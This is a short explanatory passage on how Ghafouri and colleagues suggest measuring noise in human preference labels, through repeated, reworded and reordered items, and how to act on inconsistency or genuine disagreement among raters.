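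For preference labels, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend measuring noise during data collection by showing people a few items twice, rewording some questions and changing the order of the responses. The results can indicate which remedy to use. If people score the same item differently each time, the developer can drop or down-weight those ratings. If their scores change with the wording, the question needs rewriting. If each person is consistent but people disagree with one another, the disagreement may be genuine, and a filter that removes the minority's labels could discard correct data. Repeated questions won't reveal that people consistently understand a word like "helpful" in different ways, so the researchers suggest comparing groups of raters and interviewing some of them.
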